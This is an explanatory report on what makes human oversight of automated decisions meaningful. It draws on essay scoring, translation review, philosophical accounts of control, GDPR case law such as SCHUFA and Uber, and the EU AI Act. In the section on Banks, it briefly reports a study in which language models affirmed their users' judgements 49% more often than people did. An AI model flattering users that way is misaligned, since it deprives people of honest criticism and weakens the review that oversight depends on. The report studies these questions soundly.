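# Meaningful Human Oversight of Automated Judgement Calls and Its Effect on Output Quality

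## Judgement calls by software and the ways people check them

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person watch, check and, where necessary, change what software produces. The software may translate a contract, grade an essay, mark a suspicious patch on a scan or estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calls such oversight meaningful when the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and not when it is only a procedural formality. Under this definition, showing that oversight is meaningful requires finding out whether it improved the decisions, not just whether a person was assigned to review them. That is hard to find out for many of these decisions.

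### Judgement calls and calculations

A judgement call is a decision that no fixed rule settles, so competent people may differ over it, whereas everyone who does a calculation correctly gets the same result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same distinction in an interview with Thought Economics, saying that computation requires no judgement and that the essence of judgement is the possibility of reasonable disagreement. Lawyers similarly distinguish rules from "standards". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives a speed limit of 45 miles per hour as an example of a rule and a duty to take reasonable care as an example of a standard, because whoever applies that duty must weigh what care was appropriate.

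Translating a bank's English message to a customer into German requires a judgement call about tone. The word "you" can become the formal "Sie" or the familiar "du", and even two good translators who know the bank may choose differently.

Essay grading involves both fixed rules and judgement calls. Texas uses software to score the written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, the software gives zero to any essay of eight words or fewer, which requires only counting. It also gives each longer essay a mark from 0 to 3 for its ideas. This takes judgement, because the scoring guide describes what a 2 looks like but doesn't settle whether a particular essay deserves one.

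In a benefit claim, comparing an applicant's total income with a limit is arithmetic. But if the declared income conflicts with official records, somebody first has to decide which figure to believe. The EDPS gives such a conflict as an example of a case that software should hand over to a person.

### Deciding and advising

In a fully automated decision, the software's output takes effect without anyone acting on it. In decision support, the software makes a recommendation and a person formally decides, as when a judge reads a risk score before passing sentence.

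The distinction is easier to draw on paper than in an office. In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, introduced a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the decision about custody, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements like this. Frequent agreement doesn't prove the point by itself, since people ought to follow a good tool most of the time. What matters is whether the officers would have noticed a bad recommendation. (Courts and regulators have their own tests for when a person's part is large enough to count.)

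### Forms of review

Organisations check software in several different ways, which an invented example can help to distinguish. A German landlord's letter contains the sentence "Der Mieter muss die Wohnung beim Auszug nicht streichen", which means that the tenant does not have to paint the flat when moving out. The software translates this as "The tenant must not paint the flat when moving out." The translation is fluent and plausible, but it forbids the tenant from doing something that the original makes optional.

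**Approval before the output takes effect.** The landlord's agency holds every letter until an employee approves it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate, as opposed to a switch, where the letter goes out by default unless someone stops it in time. An employee who reads only English sees nothing wrong and approves the letter. An employee with the German alongside could spot the error, but can only accept or refuse the sentence. A gate ensures that someone approves the letter, but not that they read it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes substantive review from ceremonial sign-off, and cites repeated warnings that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the output is fluent enough.

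**Editing a draft.** In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine translation instead of translating the source text from scratch. The translator sees both texts and may change any word, so fixing an error takes seconds. Noticing one is harder, because the translator reads the source text with the machine's version already in view. Baum and Laux distinguish a judgement that a person could have formed independently from one that depends on how the machine presents the matter, and they treat the difference as one of degree. Post-editing can be closer to either kind, and much depends on which text the translator reads first.

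The translator can judge independently by writing an English sentence before seeing the machine's, then comparing the two. When "does not have to paint" appears next to "must not paint", the contradiction is hard to miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write and test software, lists recording a judgement before the machine's verdict among its conditions for effective review, and suggests tracking how often the two differ. The drawback is that the person does the whole job, so the machine saves no labour. The EDPS describes a related check between two people, the four-eyes principle. In its sequential form, the second person reviews the first person's decision, while in its parallel form, neither knows what the other decided.

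**In some systems, people review only the cases that the software refers to them.** The Texas engine scores every answer and estimates how likely its score is to match a human one. Answers in the lowest tenth on that estimate go to human readers, as do answers with unusual features. In spring 2024 the state scored about 9.7 million answers this way, and roughly 16% went to people because of low confidence (more than a tenth, because two successive versions of the engine each flagged their own lowest tenth). The Texas Education Agency found that the engine did perform poorly on these answers, which are the kind a useful rule should refer. But such a rule could miss a case like the landlord's letter. "Must not paint" is ordinary English, so the software may well rate it highly, and then no reviewer sees it. The research that *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026)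 reviews has not settled when to refer cases, which to put first or who should take them.

If a reviewer checks a random one in twenty letters at the end of each month, any given letter has a 5% chance of being checked, and by then the tenant has read it. The reviewer can send a correction and have the software adjusted, but Baum and Laux point out that this kind of periodic review changes future outputs and comes too late for those already issued. If the agency holds the whole batch until the check is over, the reviewer can correct the sampled letters before they are sent. Texas does something close to this with a random tenth of its test answers. Human readers score them without seeing the scoring engine's result, and the human score becomes the official one. The EDPS notes that errors in cases outside a sample may go unnoticed and that the people affected have no immediate redress.

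People can also check software's judgement calls by hearing appeals, but the person affected has to ask first. Our tenant has an English letter that makes sense, and so has no reason to complain. Texas schools have more to go on. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), they can request a human rescore for a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores.

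People had given the original grade in 42% of the cases behind that last number, so it is not a count of the engine's mistakes. That share is large, since human readers gave the final grade on only about 28% of answers in spring 2024, though they also get the borderline and odd ones. Schools also choose which answers to contest. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational policy, told The Austin Chronicle that earlier rescoring results were a cause for concern but not decisive evidence against automated grading, which seems right.

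Many organisations combine these forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that assesses applicants from transcripts of what they said. A person handling individual applicants can ignore the software's evaluation and assess someone afresh, while a colleague monitoring the overall pattern can switch the evaluation off for everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common shorthand in which a person is "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they monitor and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and look only at aggregate results.

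### Three rates

Three rates are useful for comparing reviewers. The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. The *false-correction rate* is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer makes worse. The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly.

Organisations can calculate the override rate from their records without knowing which outputs were right, so the rate doesn't measure quality. For example, three reviewers might check 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, with every change either repairing a wrong output or spoiling a right one.

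| Reviewer | Errors put right (of 20) | Correct outputs spoiled (of 80) | Catch rate | False-correction rate | Override rate | Wrong outputs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 90% | 2.5% | 20% | 4 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20 |

Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, but A removes most of the machine's errors, while B's final outputs contain more errors than the machine made. B even does worse than C, who approves everything. B's results are what one would expect from someone who changes every fifth output without looking. The net effect of review depends on both of the other rates and on how often the machine is wrong.

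An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure alone doesn't show how well the officers caught the tool's errors. They caught all of them if the tool was wrong in 5% of cases and those were exactly the cases where they didn't follow it. But if it was wrong in a quarter of cases, they missed most of its errors. Complete agreement with a tool tells us a little more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing at all.

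Measuring the catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, and one way to know is to plant them. Airport security uses software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they found or missed them. Planting errors makes it possible to count exactly how many are caught, at least for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

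### When experts disagree about the right answer

The table is based on the assumption that 20 outputs were wrong. For judgement calls, someone has to establish which outputs are wrong. The answer a study treats as right is its *reference standard*, which may be a biopsy result, a later outcome such as a new arrest, or the verdict of an expert panel.

Experts differ more than most people expect. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, describe doctors who give different diagnoses to identical patients and judges who sentence the same crime differently. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual figure was around 55%, according to Evan Nesterak's summary of the book's finding in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. A noise audit, the method behind such figures, compares the answers that several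 people who do the same job give to the same realistic case. If their answers differ, the audit shows that some of them must be off even when nobody knows the correct answer, but it doesn't identify who is off.

On the Texas tests, trained readers disagreed more often when scoring took more judgement. On one-point questions that asked pupils to rewrite a sentence clearly and correctly, two readers gave the same score between 89.7% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the question. On the essay marks for ideas and for conventions of language, they agreed only 59.6% to 73.5% of the time. If two essay readers are more than a point apart, an expert decides and the expert's mark counts double. Otherwise the two marks are added together. This gives every essay an official score, but the rule is a convention for settling disagreement, and under a different one some of the engine's "errors" would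 count as correct scores.

So suppose the engine gives an essay a 2, and a reviewer raises it to a 3. Whether this is a catch or a false correction depends on whom we ask, and on the essays a second reader would often have disagreed with the first. Nor does agreement among experts settle everything. Kahneman divides error into *bias*, the average error, and *noise*, the scatter around that average:

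mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Averaging several independent judgements reduces noise but not bias the judges share. If all the members of a panel mark dialect too harshly, their averaged marks will form a consistent but biased reference standard, and software trained on those marks will score well against it.

Reviewers sometimes change output that contains no error. If a post-editor changes "need not paint" to "does not have to paint", the override rate rises but the quality of the translation stays the same. For tasks without a clear right answer, the EDPS says that reviewers need criteria for what counts as a good decision. Without them, a study may measure the reviewers' tastes.

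### Accepting too much and changing too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow a recommendation even when it conflicts with their training or other information in front of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. An employee who approves letters without reading them shows automation bias even if every letter is correct.

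Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction, by changing outputs that were fine or redoing work unnecessarily. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee software that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for borderline cases, or for the kinds of answer that the software seemed to grade badly, and were happier with that approach.

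Automation bias tends to lower the catch rate, and needless changes raise the false-correction rate. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore raise both rates. Whether the outputs improve depends on which rate rises more and on how many errors there were to catch.

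## What philosophers mean by meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step that could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, pointed to this conflict. Someone always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so almost any weapon is under human control in a weak sense.

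Article 36 therefore called for *meaningful* control over each individual attack. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 (2016) later added that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, with no clear awareness of what is going on, isn't exercising substantive control. An employee who approves an English letter without being able to read the German original is in a similar position, though much less is at stake. The words "individual attack" also matter, because Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the idea of an attack over larger areas and longer periods, until a single human judgement covered many strikes. Similarly,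 an office lets one judgement cover many cases when an employee approves five hundred letters with one click.

### Tracking and tracing

States and campaigners adopted the phrase, but it was too loosely defined for engineers to build to. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give a definition that engineers could use. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on what makes people responsible for their actions. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia who knows they ought to help a stranger in the street, but cannot leave the house, does not meet the first condition.

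Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from a single mind to a combination of people and machines. A translation program, the screen that displays its output and the employee who approves it can then count as one decision-making system. Such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or devices separate a person from the final effect. People must also be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, under which a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. For the landlord's letters in the previous section, this gives two conditionals:

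- If a translation were wrong, the letter would not go out as it stood.
- If a translation were right, the letter would go out with its meaning intact.

These conditionals resemble a high catch rate and a low false-correction rate, except that they also cover letters that might have arrived but didn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Because no real system gets every conceivable input right, they allow for a threshold of reliability that depends on the system's purpose.

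The relevant reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator rather than the reviewer, and they may be bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the intended result, has that weapon under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system.

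*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately react to them morally, for instance by blaming them, because of those effects. They may have played their part long before anything went wrong. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to respond to reasons at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

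Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. Suppose that the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have the understanding that tracing requires, but no one person both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The same problem would arise at a translation agency if the software supplier knew that its program confuses "must not" with "does not have to" but left the checking to the agency, and the agency's manager did not know about the error.

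Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control matters wherever automated systems affect basic rights, including in healthcare and the handling of personal data. Their first civilian example was self-driving cars. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later worked out the tracking condition for cars that switch between human and automated driving. A car should follow the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road. If it cannot deal safely with cyclists, planners can give automated cars separate lanes. Similarly, an agency can avoid using software for tenancy law if the software handles it badly.

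### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask about the person who does the overseeing. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. On their definition, a reviewer is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

- **Causal power:** they can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, for instance by changing the output or stopping its effects.
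- **Epistemic access:** they have sufficient knowledge of the decision in front of them, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on any course of action open to them, and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** they intend to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

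Human overseers must have real causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for things like a stop button that doesn't work, or an intervention that people in the workplace ignore by default. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and the EDPS notes that the external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

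Self-control can fail without any misconduct. Monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective in that case. The EDPS adopts their four conditions but restates self-control as the agency to override the system when appropriate, which leaves out staying attentive to the work.

Intentions are harder to design for. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with their tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but management put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy. Faas and colleagues concede that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, but think that motivating and satisfying work makes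 good intentions more likely.

Several conditions often fail together. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, so on paper they had causal power. But the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

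Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, so they sum up their definition in a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

A reviewer can therefore be fully responsible and still ineffective. Their example is a racist overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately overrides its high rankings of people of colour.

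More recently, Melanie Fink has used three markers to organise the oversight requirements of the EU's AI Act: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment in which they work (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). Authority and comprehension correspond closely to causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues treat the environment as helping or hindering their four conditions, since time pressure or a badly designed job can undermine any of them.

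### Control without improvement, and improvement without control

The EDPS judges whether oversight is meaningful mainly by whether decisions improve, though its definition also mentions that the person is in a position to monitor the system in a substantive way. Article 36, by contrast, chose "meaningful" over "effective" because it wanted a term based on principle rather than outcomes. Sterz and colleagues take a middle position, starting from the outcome of lower risk and working out what a person needs to achieve it.

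The table below applies the definitions to four invented reviewers to show how far the definitions diverge. None of the authors discusses these cases, so the verdicts are open to argument. The verdicts in the EDPS column depend only on whether decisions improve.

| Reviewer | EDPS | Sterz and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees, because the software is always right | Not meaningful | Effective, if able to catch an error | Under control, if an error would have changed the response |
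| Has full authority but cannot see the source text | Not meaningful | Not effective | No control through this reviewer |
| Improves accuracy by luck | Meaningful | Not effective | Not under control |
| Answers for every decision but adds errors | Not meaningful | Probably not effective | Possibly under control |

Suppose the agency's software translates 1,000 letters without a mistake, and a bilingual reviewer approves them all. The review improved nothing, so on a literal reading of the EDPS's definition it was not meaningful. That seems harsh if the reviewer read every letter and would have stopped a bad one. A defender of the outcome definition could reply that we should also count errors that might have occurred. This is a sensible change, but it makes the definition depend on what the reviewer would have done, which is very close to tracking.

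A reviewer who reads each letter before approving it leaves the same record as a colleague who approves the same letters without reading them. Planting errors in some of the letters could show who is reading them. But even an attentive reviewer may stop paying attention. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for reviewers to turn their attention to other work.

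**The reviewer who cannot see the source text** does not have meaningful control under any of these accounts. This employee can refuse any letter but has no way of knowing which ones to refuse. Sterz and colleagues observe that the AI Act's list of oversight measures mentions interpreting a system's output but not understanding its input. Here the employee can read the English output but cannot see the German source.

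Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also look beyond the employee. They argue that pilots should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, whoever designed a review screen without the German on it bears much of the responsibility for a bad letter. The letters might even be under meaningful human control because of someone else in the agency, while the employee's approval contributes nothing.

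A reviewer might dislike the phrase "must not" and change it to "does not have to" wherever it appears. In a month when the software keeps mistranslating "muss nicht" as "must not", this happens to fix every error. Then a correctly translated letter forbids smoking in the cellar, and the reviewer informs the tenants that they do not have to smoke there. The first month's results pass the outcome test, but tracking was absent all along because the reviewer was responding to a phrase and not to its meaning, much as the classifier responded to snow. Sterz and colleagues would presumably say that the reviewer lacked epistemic access. A more varied set of letters would have exposed the problem sooner, so a good result on a narrow sample is weak evidence of meaningful review.

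**The answerable reviewer who adds errors** is the hardest of the four cases. A senior translator reads everything, understands the software's limits, and explains and signs each change. The software gets 5 letters out of 100 wrong. The translator corrects 2 of them but spoils 6 that were right, leaving 9 wrong. The decisions are worse, but the EDPS's separate definition of *effective* oversight lists accountability among the benefits, and the translator does well on that. Tracing succeeds, but whether tracking succeeds depends on how much reliability the task demands.

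For Sterz and colleagues, the translator's knowledge must be "sufficient". They say a reviewer can be ignorant of some things and still have enough epistemic access, provided they know enough to achieve the relevant objectives. A translator who leaves more wrong letters than they found probably doesn't know enough. But the only way to discover this is to count the errors, so even an account based on the reviewer's capacities needs evidence about results.

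The value of accountability depends on the decision. The publisher of a furniture manual may care only about the number of mistakes, but a defendant has reason to want a person who can explain a custody decision and answer for it, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on moral responsibility in overseeing a drone, similarly suggests that knowledge and causal influence are especially important when oversight is meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, and perhaps less critical when its main purpose is to improve performance.

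### Vagueness, blame and colleagues

Critics complain that "meaningful human control" can mean too many things. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some then applied the phrase to whole weapon systems, and others to certain critical functions. Article 36 replied that any other adjective, such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", would leave the same question open, and that "meaningful" marks a threshold negotiators still have to define. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their own definition by arguing that a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different kinds of power and knowledge.

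These are good replies for a treaty negotiation or a general theory. They are less help to a manager who wants to know whether a particular reviewer qualifies, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that people who agree that tracking is required may still disagree about which reasons a system should track. Two examiners who value originality differently could reach opposite verdicts on whether the same essay-marking software is under control.

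A more serious worry is that oversight gives an organisation someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on a person with limited control.

Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes,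 but points out that other people had designed the control room and that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Both philosophical accounts have an answer to this. If the operators could not have known the state of the reactor, they lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires, and tracing leads back to designers and managers. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk. But these answers concern who deserves the blame, whereas Elish describes who receives it. If an agency prints an employee's name at the bottom of every letter, angry tenants will ring that employee even when someone else deserves the blame. People in this position may notice the mismatch between blame and responsibility. In the drone experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally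 connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects to the focus on one person and one machine. Banks argues that good oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. The argument draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction with others. For example, a translator who is unsure about a clause might once have asked a colleague, but may not bother if the software offers a confident sentence. Over time, both the translator and the colleague then lose some of the knowledge they would need to catch the software's mistakes.

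Sterz and colleagues could accept most of this. They already mention teamwork and job design among the things that help or hinder a reviewer, so they could treat the relationships Banks describes as a source of epistemic access. But Banks goes further and denies that the capacity for oversight is a skill professionals can apply regardless of their social surroundings. If that is right, testing a reviewer alone at a desk may be a poor predictor of how well they will do in a busy office, or in one where nobody talks.

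The evidence for this is still indirect. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, which is a reason to doubt that a chatbot can replace a critical colleague. The study doesn't show that reviewers who consult each other less also catch fewer errors. An agency could test this by planting the same errors in two batches of letters and letting only one group of reviewers talk to each other.

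## What law and regulators accept as meaningful human review

European data protection law treats decisions differently depending on whether a person really took part in them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

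If a person takes a meaningful part in a decision before it is made, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the affected person obtain human intervention afterwards. The landlord's mistranslated letter would probably fall outside Article 22, since translating a letter is not a decision about the tenant. Refusing a loan is much closer to what the article covers.

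Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that a rule covering only decisions that are "solely" automated, read literally, lets an organisation escape it by adding any nominal human step. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines on Article 22, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concedes in its consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful" and that court decisions are scarce.

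The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article applies until those talks produce a law.

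### What the courts made of the humans involved

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline of its method and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. On this view, the human in the process was whoever handled the application at the lender.

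The EU Court of Justice rejected that view in December 2023 (case C-634/21), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court also worried that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

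The Court's test in SCHUFA is how heavily the outcome depends on the score. A lender that almost always follows an accurate score depends on it as heavily as one that almost always follows an inaccurate score. The Court did not examine how carefully any loan officer had worked, so the ruling establishes when the law treats a score as a decision, but not whether the loan officers improved anything.

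Software that only selects people for a closer look can be treated differently. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised on selection tools used by the tax, benefits and customs services. According to a Dutch parliamentary record's summary of the advice (Tweede Kamer, 2025), these services may select cases automatically without a specific law if the selection only prompts steps such as asking questions, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human handling. The services must also meet other conditions, including investigating and addressing the risk of discrimination beforehand (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

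The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the people involved when it ruled in April 2023 on Uber's deactivation of the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber told the courts that its software only raised signals, that a specialist team in Kraków investigated them, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. The district court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision, and Uber had not established what its employees were qualified to judge.

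Given this result, adding a second reviewer does not seem to be enough to make a review meaningful. Two people who look at the same fraud signal and never hear the driver's explanation may well make the same mistake.

Ola, another ride-hailing company, had deducted money from a driver's earnings for trips that its system classed as invalid. The district court found that no person had intervened beforehand. On appeal, the court ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in its automated decisions. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an Austrian court ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

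### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The GDPR leaves courts to work out afterwards whether a person was really involved. The EU's AI Act instead sets out in advance what an overseer must be able to do, though only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Under Article 14, reproduced in its current form by Osborne Clarke (2026), the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

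- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law deems it disproportionate.

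Nearly all of Article 14's requirements concern giving overseers the ability or opportunity to oversee the system well. An overseer who understands automation bias can still approve a bad recommendation. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 14 does not require an accuracy figure for the system and its overseer together. A recruiter could therefore know how often a tool is wrong without knowing whether review by hiring managers makes its errors rarer or more common.

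The high-risk rules do not yet apply. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act, moving the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Council of the EU (2026), the official text of the amending law, attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 14 itself.

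A company that follows those standards can presume that it complies with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

The amending law may also change where Article 14 applies. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which requirements can be limited for AI in certain regulated products, where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The law has also softened the duty to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organisations must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any particular employee reaches a given level.

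### The UK and the recruiters who thought they were reviewing

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the word "meaningful" into the statutory definition of a solely automated decision. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, this is a decision with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, regards the change as clarifying its existing guidance. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, says that all the Act's provisions affecting data protection law are now in force.

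The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. In the UK, an employer can now generally make a decision without meaningful human involvement if it applies safeguards, such as letting people contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. (Stricter rules remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.) So an employer that overstates its managers' involvement may deny applicants these safeguards, even though it could lawfully have automated the decision.

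The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on automated recruitment, suggests that this happens often. Most of the employers the regulator dealt with thought they were using decision support. Their software typically scored applicants for "fit", and hiring managers had to review the scores and select people for the next stage by hand. The evidence indicated that, in practice, the employers were making solely automated decisions.

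The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In its case study, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores and can open every applicant's answers, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red applicants as solely automated, even though the manager makes them.

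A single recruitment process can include both meaningfully reviewed and solely automated decisions. A recruiter might properly review the successful applicants but only click to confirm the software's rejections, even though rejected applicants have more reason to want a review. The ICO therefore expects meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate. It does not count the work of the specialists who configure the scoring model, because they finish long before the software scores any particular applicant. Some philosophical accounts of control give designers a larger role.

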